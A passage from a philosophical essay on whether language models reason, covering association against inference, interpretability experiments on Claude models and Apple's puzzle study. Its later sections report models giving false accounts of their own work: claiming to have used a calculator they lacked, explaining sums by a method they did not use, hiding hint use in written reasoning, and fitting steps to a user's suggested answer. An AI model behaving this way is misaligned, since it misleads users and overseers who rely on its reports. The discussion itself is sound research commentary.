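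The second premise relies on a view about what evidence a model has. Shanahan (2022), in *Talking About Large Language Models*, argued that any question we ask a model is really about which words are likely to come next, and that further training doesn't change this. Stoljar and Zhang similarly hold that if ChatGPT had beliefs to reason from, they would be about patterns of words, such as the belief that "Paris" usually follows "The capital of France is". If it concluded from this that Paris is the capital of France, it would be confusing words with things, whereas if it concluded only that "Paris" will probably come next, it might be inferring correctly, but only about words.

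Inferring facts about the world from facts about words can still be reasonable, though. Someone who finds that nearly every encyclopaedia completes "The capital of France is" with "Paris" has good evidence that Paris is the capital, as long as she has reason to think encyclopaedias are usually right. It is also disputed whether a model's states are only about words. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein (2024) find quite strong evidence that language models represent the world, although they leave open whether these representations amount to beliefs.

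Gottlieb and colleagues instead dispute the first premise. Stoljar and Zhang defend it by imagining an individual who never responds correctly to its evidence, and say it would be better to conclude that this individual isn't a thinker than that it is an extremely irrational one. Gottlieb and colleagues see no reason to accept this. Being irrational in the relevant sense means making incorrect inferences, and anyone who makes inferences, even incorrect ones, is thinking.

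They point out that a teacher who finds a bad inference in a pupil's work marks it wrong but doesn't conclude that the pupil made no inference. Someone to whom a straight stick looks bent still sees the stick. In Buckner's lion example, a lioness may attack a giraffe when a storm has left the sand in the riverbed slightly too thin to trap it. She may get kicked in the head, but she has still made a judgment.

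These are examples of single mistakes, whereas Stoljar and Zhang have in mind something that never gets anything right. If a pupil's answers had no connection with the sums on the page, his teacher would probably say that he wasn't adding, rather than that he was adding badly. We can recognise one answer as a bad sum because so many of the others are right or nearly right. So although bad inferences are inferences, it doesn't follow that anything could make *only* bad ones.

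Stoljar and Zhang's example doesn't establish their premise either. It shows at most that a thinker must get *something* right, but the premise is that a thinker gets most things right. A pupil who did a third of his sums correctly, by methods his teacher could recognise, would certainly be adding. And if thinkers only have to make some correct inferences, the argument works against ChatGPT only if ChatGPT would make none, which is hard to maintain once we allow that what people write can be evidence about the world.

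### Four ways of changing a model

Although Gottlieb and colleagues reject this argument, they doubt that language models reason. They count association as thinking, as when the word "unscrupulous" makes someone think of lawyers, and they think that if models think at all, they only associate. They base this conclusion on how we can change what a model does, rather than on the fact that a model is a network of weighted connections, since such a network might carry out rules.

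The argument starts from Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum's banana example, which illustrated that a reason can end an inference but not an association. Someone who once vomited after eating a fish dish may feel sick when she smells it, but the association will weaken if she keeps smelling it without being ill. Psychologists call this extinction. Counterconditioning attaches an opposite reward or punishment to a response. For example, a dog that gets an electric shock whenever it tries to leave the yard will eventually stop trying. Gottlieb and colleagues therefore propose that a step from one thought to another is probably an association if extinction and counterconditioning can directly change it but reasons can't.

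Developers can change a language model by training it further on new text. A model trained only on the sentence "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously" will always follow "sleep" with "furiously". If its developers then train it on all of Wikipedia, where those words rarely occur together, it will start to follow "sleep" with a word like "peacefully" instead. Gottlieb and colleagues call this extinction.

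Developers can also fine-tune a model, often by having people score its answers. A model trained on internet forums might tell users, "That's a stupid question." If people give such answers low scores, training changes the model's settings until it stops giving them. Gottlieb and colleagues call this counterconditioning, though they don't assume that a low score feels like anything to the model.

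A third method is to change the temperature, a setting that controls how the model picks a token from the probabilities it has calculated. At zero the model always picks the most probable token. At higher temperatures it picks less probable ones more often, so it might answer "France, which is in Europe" instead of "France". Gottlieb and colleagues say that changing the temperature doesn't act directly on any particular step of thought. They compare it to putting electrodes in your brain that make you think of food whenever you try to solve an equation, which would tell us nothing about how you thought before.

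They are right about temperature, but extinction and reasoning are harder to separate than they suggest. If food no longer follows the sound of a bell, that is good evidence that the bell has stopped signalling food. Wikipedia is likewise good evidence about which words usually follow "sleep". We can tell an association from an inference only when repetition and reasons would lead to different results. In such cases, the arithmetic of training supports Gottlieb and colleagues. The one-number program moved towards its target by an amount that depended only on the input and the error, and it would have moved towards a mistaken target of 30 in the same way. Training a model on a false sentence makes it more likely to produce that sentence, even if the model has also trained on a good argument against it.

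### Changing an answer by argument

The remaining method is to talk to the model, which Gottlieb and colleagues admit is the hardest to classify. Suppose someone types that 1 goes with 3, 2 with 5 and 3 with 7, and asks what goes with 4. Models answer 9, as if they had noticed the rule "double it and add one". Nobody had repeatedly paired 4 with 9 or rewarded the answer, and Gottlieb and colleagues grant that this doesn't look much like association. But they deny that it is a response to reasons, on these grounds:

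1. A fact can be someone's own reason for changing her mind only if she believes it.
2. A model's beliefs, if it has any, are stored in its settings.
3. Talking to a model doesn't change its settings.
4. So nothing that we tell a model in conversation can be its reason for changing its answer.

Gottlieb and colleagues support the first step by distinguishing having a reason from acting on it. Vegetables are healthy, which is a reason to eat them, but it isn't *your* reason if you only eat them to please your parents. Similarly, if we tell a model that Baltimore is not in Texas, we give it a reason to stop saying that Baltimore is the capital of Texas. They argue that this can't be the model's own reason, because the model can't come to believe what we told it.

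The second step is doubtful. Gottlieb and colleagues count two kinds of state as thoughts: standing beliefs, which people keep even when asleep, and judgments made at a particular moment. Only standing beliefs need lasting settings. During a conversation, the model's calculations depend on what people have already typed, and a momentary judgment could consist in the temporary states these calculations produce. A fixed program whose memory changes can do whatever a program that changes its own rules can do, which also counts against giving the settings so much weight. In a conversation, the text so far is part of that memory.

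People don't need lasting changes to respond to reasons either. Someone with severe amnesia may follow an argument and give up a conclusion because of it, and she was reasoning even if she forgets the discussion ten minutes later. Gottlieb and colleagues mention that "a language model" might mean either the underlying model or one of its many running copies, and hope that nothing depends on which. But a conversation changes what one copy will say next without changing the underlying model, so the answer may depend on which of them is supposed to be the thinker.

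Cappelen and Dever's conversation with ChatGPT about marbles is a good test of the argument. Learning that a marble was small was enough to make ChatGPT give up its near certainty that the marble was red, and the size was relevant only because of what they had already said about the bag. Gottlieb and colleagues could reply that this didn't break any habit, since ChatGPT would be just as confident at the start of a new conversation. But so would a person who heard the first description again. She still accepts her original inference, but has learned something that changes the conclusion.

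Not every model responds to a correction in this way. When Rapaport's correspondent told ChatGPT in 2024 that "threads" has no *u*, it apologised and repeated its answer. And a model that does change its answer might be reacting to being contradicted, as people sometimes do. We could test this with questions that a model answers wrongly, continuing each one in three separate conversations. In the first we give a sound argument for the right answer, in the second we give the same argument with one step broken, and in the third we only insist that the model is wrong. If it changes its answer equally often in all three, the argument made no difference. It would be much harder to call the model's steps mere associations if it usually changed its answer after the sound argument but not the broken one, and kept its correct answers when someone argued badly against them.

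Gottlieb and colleagues consider one other way in which conversation might supply reasons. Models have a mechanism called attention, which gives some parts of the text more influence than others over the next calculation, and an argument might work by directing attention to what matters. They reply, following the philosopher Susanna Siegel, that attention is only rational or irrational when an inference controls it. For instance, an employer is irrational if a conclusion he drew from prejudice determines which parts of a CV he reads. So we would first have to know whether models make inferences. This is a fair reply about attention, but it doesn't affect the experiment with three conversations, which assumes nothing about how an argument has its effect.

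### The same test applied to people

Human brains also learn by physical adjustment. When a woman changes her mind because of something she read, some connections between her neurons become stronger or weaker, and a neurologist could describe this without mentioning reasons. If adjusting the strength of connections ruled out reasoning, nobody would reason. Gottlieb and colleagues avoid this mistake because they classify a change by what causes it rather than what it consists of. They also explicitly reject the argument that models can't think because all they do is linear algebra.

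Even so, their test gives the right result for someone who knows that flying is safe but still panics on planes, but it has trouble with some other people. One is a man who is convinced that his neighbours are plotting against him and can explain away all evidence to the contrary. No argument changes his mind, though months of conditioning might. By this test his steps are probably associations, yet he seems to be making inferences, though very bad ones. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum's logician, who has decided that *modus ponens* is invalid but whose mind still works by it, raises a similar problem. Her step is as clear an inference as any, but reasons don't stop her from making it. If nothing could stop her, the test gives no result, and if only conditioning could, it gives the wrong one. Gottlieb and colleagues allow for exceptions, since they say only that such steps are *probably* associations,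 but these exceptions suggest that resistance to argument is weak evidence about what kind of step someone is making.

People nevertheless differ from language models as companies usually run them. A person convinced by an argument often still believes its conclusion a year later. An argument can affect the rest of a conversation with a language model, but the model's lasting settings change only in training, which adjusts them toward a target whether or not anyone has given a reason for that target. Developers could reduce the difference by letting a model keep notes for later conversations, much as someone with amnesia might rely on a diary. They could also train it on conclusions it had reached by argument, though training would instill a bad conclusion just as effectively.

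This difference affects whether a model can keep improving its beliefs over time. It doesn't show that the steps a model takes within a conversation are only associations. Whether they are depends on what happens inside the model between reading an argument and answering, and researchers can examine that in far more detail than they can examine the same process in a living brain.

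## What has been found inside language models

Researchers can now trace some of the steps a language model takes from a question to an answer. Their findings can't affect every side of the dispute. Searle granted from the start that a computer might run any program, so learning more about a model's program gives him no reason to change his mind. The objections raised by Ross and the Vatican also apply to all machines, however complex.

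The findings matter more to people who hold that some programs think and others don't. Block judged his lookup-table machine unintelligent because of how it produced its replies, and we can't tell from a conversation how a language model produces its replies. The findings also matter to anyone who wants to know which abilities a system has, or whether it gave an answer because the evidence supported that answer.

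Finding a step that looks like inference does not show that the model infers. Gottlieb and colleagues use vision as an example. A woman's visual system has to work out the shape of a cup from patterns of light on her retinas, which involves a kind of inference, but nobody thinks that *she* infers anything when she sees the cup. Similarly, part of a model might make inferences that the model as a whole does not.

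### "It only predicts the next word"

Millière and Buckner use the term "redescription fallacy" for concluding that a system can't have an ability because we can also describe what it does in simpler terms. Some people reason this way about language models, arguing that there is nothing of interest to find inside them because they only predict the next word. By the same reasoning, Millière and Buckner point out, a piano couldn't produce harmony, since it is only a set of hammers striking strings. To make the argument valid, a critic would have to show that nothing that fits the simpler description could have the ability.

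A language model's task is to predict the next word, but it could do this in different ways. A clerk who has to predict the next figure in an account book could write the most common figure or add up the column. A big enough lookup table would also predict well, so we have to look at the process inside the model to learn how it makes its predictions.

### Changing a representation to see what happens

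A language model calculates in layers. It keeps a long list of numbers for each piece of text, and each layer alters the list in turn. A concept such as Texas usually corresponds to a pattern across many of these numbers. Researchers can look for the pattern by comparing the numbers when the text is about Texas with the numbers when it isn't.

Finding the pattern doesn't show that the model uses it. Suppose a company's files record the height of everyone who applies for a job. An investigator could read the heights from the files, but the manager who does the hiring may never look at them. To find out whether height matters, the investigator could change the figures and see whether different people get jobs. Researchers test a model in much the same way:

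1. They find a pattern that seems to represent something.
2. They predict how the output would differ if the pattern were different and everything else stayed the same.
3. They change the pattern while the model is running and check the prediction.

The prediction has to be specific. Damage to almost any part of a computer can spoil its answers, so a wrong answer is weak evidence. The evidence is much stronger when the answer changes to exactly the one that would be right if the altered representation were true.

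### From Dallas to Austin

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) reports tests of this kind on Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model that Anthropic released in October 2024. When given the words "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", the model answered "Austin". It might have memorised this answer, or worked out first that Dallas is in Texas and then that the capital of Texas is Austin.

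To form a hypothesis, the researchers used a method from a companion paper, *Circuit Tracing*. They trained a more readable stand-in for parts of the model and traced which parts of the stand-in affected others. The trace led from Dallas to Texas, and from Texas and "capital" together to Austin. Since the stand-in only approximates the model, they then tested the model itself. Suppressing the patterns for Dallas weakened those for Texas but hardly changed those for naming a capital, and the model named other state capitals. When they replaced the Texas patterns with California patterns found using a question about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento".

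A machine that looked up the whole question in a table would have no step at which anyone could replace Texas with California. The model therefore did more than retrieve a stored answer in this case. The trace also contained a direct path from Dallas to Austin, which suggests that the model used a memorised shortcut alongside the two steps.

Someone who claims that models only associate can accept all of this. "Dallas" might activate "Texas", and "Texas" and "capital" together might activate "Austin", without the model treating any fact as support for another. The experiment shows that the answer depended on an intermediate step, but not whether that step was an inference or an association.

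A rhyming couplet from the same study bears more directly on next-word prediction. The first line was "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and the model continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Patterns for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. When the researchers suppressed the pattern for "rabbit", the model changed the middle of the line to lead up to "habit". They also inserted a pattern for "rabbit" or "green" at the line break in 25 other poems, and the model ended its line with the inserted word in 70 percent of cases. So although the model writes one word at a time, its choice of a word can depend on one it hasn't written yet. If something like this had happened inside Turing's imaginary poet, its stated reason for rejecting "a spring day", that it wouldn't scan, would have been true.

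Lindsey and colleagues selected these examples from their successes. Their method gave a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they found planned rhymes in only about half of the poems. The results therefore show that a model *can* work in these ways, but not how often it does.

### Words that a model is disposed to say

Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, tested intermediate steps on newer Anthropic models and on many more questions. They began by asking how a small change in the numbers at one layer would affect the words that the model goes on to produce. For each layer ℓ, they calculated

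*J*<sub>ℓ</sub> = average of ∂*h*<sub>final</sub> / ∂*h*<sub>ℓ</sub>

Here *h*<sub>ℓ</sub> is the list of numbers at layer ℓ, and *h*<sub>final</sub> is the list at the last layer, at the same point in the text or a later one. The expression after "average of" is a rate of change, like the gradient in machine learning, but it measures the effect on the model's final numbers instead of its error. The researchers averaged it over a thousand passages of text to remove effects peculiar to a single passage. They could then multiply the model's numbers at any moment by *J*<sub>ℓ</sub> and convert the result into words as the last layer does, which gives a ranking of the words the model is disposed to say, now or later. They call the method the Jacobian lens, after the mathematical name for a table of such rates.

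When a model read "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the lens showed "spider" at the middle layers, though that word was in neither the prompt nor the answer. The researchers then measured how strongly the model's internal numbers pointed towards "spider" and "ant", and swapped the two amounts. With nothing else altered, the answer changed from 8 to 6.

Across 50 two-step questions, swapping the pattern for the intermediate concept, such as "spider" for "ant", produced the predicted answer in 54 percent of trials with Claude Haiku 4.5 and in 70 percent with both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. These swaps took effect earlier in the model than swaps of the answer itself, such as "8" for "6", by a median of about 17 percent of the model's depth. This is good evidence that the model used the intermediate concept before it had calculated the answer. If swapping "spider" had worked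 only because its pattern already contained some of the pattern for "8", both kinds of swap should have taken effect at the same depth.

Another experiment bears on the distinction between what a person infers and what her visual system infers. We treat something as the person's own thought partly because she can report it and use it for other purposes. The researchers gave Sonnet 4.5 a passage in Spanish, followed by various tasks, and exchanged "Spanish" for "French" while it read each task:

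| Task | Usual answer | Answer after the exchange |
|---|---|---|
| Name the language of the passage | Spanish | French |
| Name a famous author who wrote in it | Gabriel García Márquez | Victor Hugo |
| Name the currency used before the euro | Peseta | Franc |
| Continue the passage | Continues in Spanish | Continues in Spanish |
| Say whether the language changes partway (a French sentence has been added) | Yes | Yes |

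Across eight such passages, the exchange changed the answers to the first three kinds of task on nearly every trial but had little effect on the other two. So the model had information about the language in a form it could report and apply to new questions, and also information that guided its writing without passing through that form. Similarly, a model can break its lines at the right width without any number appearing in the lens. If someone asks how long a line is, numbers appear, and changing them changes what the model reports but not where it breaks its lines.

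The researchers also removed the most active lens patterns. In the most severe version of this test, Sonnet 4.5 got almost none of the two-step questions right, but it could still judge whether a text's tone was positive or negative and pick out answers from a passage.

Someone who believes that models think can fairly say that some of a model's states are available for many uses, in a way we associate with a person's own thoughts. This weakens the suggestion that all of a model's inference-like steps are like the hidden work of the visual system, but doesn't refute it, because a state can be available in this way without anyone thinking it.

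A doubter can point to the exchanges that failed, including nearly half of those in the smallest model. Some may have failed because the lens can detect only concepts whose name is a single token. The lens also lists concepts without showing how they are connected. If it lists "spider", "legs" and "eight", we can't tell whether the model represents that a spider has eight legs. On Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum's account, a step counts as inference only if it depends on how the parts of a thought fit together, so the experiments leave open whether these models infer in that sense.

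Gurnee and colleagues take no position on whether models have experiences, and they say their results are irrelevant to theories that tie consciousness to the brain's physical material. But the neuroscientists whose theory inspired the study, Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues (2026), hold in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* that being conscious of something is nothing more than having the information available throughout the system in this way. They also urge caution about comparing the models with people, since the models have no body and no lasting memory of their own past. If their definition of consciousness is right, a program could meet even Searle's condition that thoughts be at least potentially conscious. But Searle would reject the definition, and an experiment that assumes the definition can't show that he is wrong.

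In the same collection, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind replicates some of the findings using a model whose settings are public. This is useful because the original researchers were studying their own company's models.

### A sum and its explanation

A model's actual account of its reasoning can be quite different from what the lens shows it could say. Lindsey and colleagues traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. The model did two calculations in parallel. One estimated that the answer was near 92. The other used only the last digits, and a pattern that responds when one number ends in 6 and the other in 9 indicated that the answer ends in 5. The model answered 95, the nearest number to 92 that ends in 5.

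When the researchers asked the model how it had got this answer, it replied that it had added 6 and 9, carried the 1 and then added the tens. They also traced how it worked out the sum in that conversation, and found the same two calculations as before. They suggest that a model learns to explain sums by imitating people's written explanations, but learns to do sums by having its settings adjusted until the answers come out right. Nothing in this training ensures that the model's explanation will match its method.

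The model may still have been adding. The pattern for last digits also became active when the model was completing a reference to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. That volume came out in 1995, which is 36 years after 1959, the year before the journal was founded. When the researchers substituted the pattern for two numbers ending in 9, the model predicted 1998. A list of memorised sums wouldn't help to date a journal, so the model had learned something more general.

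People also give false accounts of how they reached a decision. Dehaene and colleagues mention experiments on "choice blindness", which Petter Johansson and others reported in 2005. Participants chose the more attractive of two photographed faces. The experimenters sometimes secretly switched the photographs, handed participants the one they had rejected, and asked why they had chosen it. Participants usually didn't notice the switch, and many gave reasons, sometimes mentioning features that only the rejected face had.

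People can, however, introspect reliably on slow reasoning that they do one step at a time, as Dehaene and colleagues note. A woman who does the sum on paper can correctly tell you that she carried the 1, but she probably can't say how she knew immediately that 6 and 9 make 15. Claude had answered in one word, so its sum was more like her immediate answer than her work on paper.

A model's explanation isn't reliable evidence of how it reasoned, even when it sounds sensible. But a false explanation doesn't prove that the model wasn't thinking, because people also give false explanations of their own reasoning.

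### Whether written reasoning is the real reasoning

Developers train many current models to write out their reasoning before answering. If a model really uses these steps, it should be more like the woman working on paper. In one of three cases that Lindsey and colleagues compared in Claude 3.5 Haiku, the model had to find the square root of 0.64. It wrote that it took the square root of 64, and the trace showed that it had.

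In another problem, the model had to find the cosine of 23,423, which it had no direct way to calculate. It wrote that it had used a calculator, although it didn't have one, and the trace showed no sign of any calculation. In the last case, someone told the model that they had worked out the final answer by hand and got 4. The final answer was 5 times the cosine, so the model divided 4 by 5 and presented 0.8 as the cosine. When the researchers suggested other answers, the model's stated calculation led to those instead, whereas in the square root problem it reached the right answer whatever they suggested.

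These three examples come from one fairly old model, but other studies have found the same problem on a larger scale. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic added hints to multiple-choice questions, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured a certain answer. When a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's written reasoning mentioned the hint 25 percent of the time, and DeepSeek R1's did so 39 percent of the time.

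People also give reasons that didn't produce their decisions. Someone who has already decided to buy an expensive car may list its advantages as if he were still deciding. The list didn't lead to his decision, though he may believe it did. This doesn't show that he never reasons, since on other occasions he changes his mind when the figures are unfavorable.

Writing out steps can also help a model reach its answer. When Gurnee and colleagues removed the lens patterns from Sonnet 4.5, it had much more trouble with school mathematics problems if it had to answer immediately than if it could write out the steps. They suggest that writing the steps down meant the model didn't have to hold them internally. A model's written reasoning may thus help produce its answer to one question but have no effect on its answer to another. To find out which, we can change a written step and see whether the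 answer changes, or change the suggested answer and see whether the steps change.

This difference matters to people who think that reasoning means responding to reasons. When the model worked backwards from 4, it was responding to what its user wanted, although it presented its answer as following from the mathematics. The numbers at least guided the same model when it found the square root. Neither case alone shows whether the model reasons.

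### Apple's puzzles

In June 2025, Parshin Shojaee, Iman Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple published *The Illusion of Thinking*, which many people took as evidence that models that write out their reasoning don't really reason. The researchers gave the models four kinds of puzzle that they could make steadily harder. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which a player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another, one disc at a time, without ever putting a larger disc on a smaller one. With *n* discs, the shortest solution takes 2<sup>*n*</sup> − 1 moves:

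| Discs | Moves needed |
|---|---|
| 3 | 7 |
| 8 | 255 |
| 10 | 1,023 |
| 15 | 32,767 |

On the easiest puzzles, models that reasoned in writing did no better than models that didn't, and sometimes did worse. The reasoning models did better on puzzles of medium difficulty, but beyond a certain level of difficulty the accuracy of both kinds fell to zero. As the reasoning models approached that level, they began to write less, although they had room to write more. Telling them the procedure for solving the Tower of Hanoi hardly helped.

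Alex Lawsen replied with *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, which he wrote with the help of a language model. He pointed out that the models had to list every move, and that the 32,767 moves needed for fifteen discs would exceed the limit on how much they could write. When he asked instead for a short program that would print the solution, several models supplied one. He also noticed that some of the puzzles had no solution. In one, pairs of people have to cross a river under certain restrictions, which is impossible with six or more pairs and a boat that holds three. The Apple researchers had counted these impossible puzzles as failures by the models.

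These criticisms explain some of the results but not all. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), by Iñaki Dellibarda Varela and colleagues, repeated two of the puzzles. When it used only river puzzles that had solutions, models solved ones with more than a hundred pairs. But they still had trouble with the Tower of Hanoi at around eight discs, even when they were allowed to solve it a few moves at a time. Eight discs need only 255 moves, well within the limit. Lawsen's test with programs is weaker than it looks, because the Tower of Hanoi is a standard exercise in programming textbooks, and the models may have remembered the program.

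A doubter can fairly conclude that those models could describe a procedure they couldn't carry out reliably. But the failure doesn't show that the models' thinking was an illusion. Most people would also make a mistake somewhere in a thousand moves, and we would say they had lost their place or got bored, not that they had never been thinking.

The models in Apple's study date from early 2025, and developers have since released much more capable ones. A current model that can write and run programs doesn't have to list the moves itself, just as a person with a computer doesn't. We therefore can't use the old scores to determine what today's models are unable to do. A newer model's success on every puzzle wouldn't settle the question either, because we would still need to know how it found the moves.
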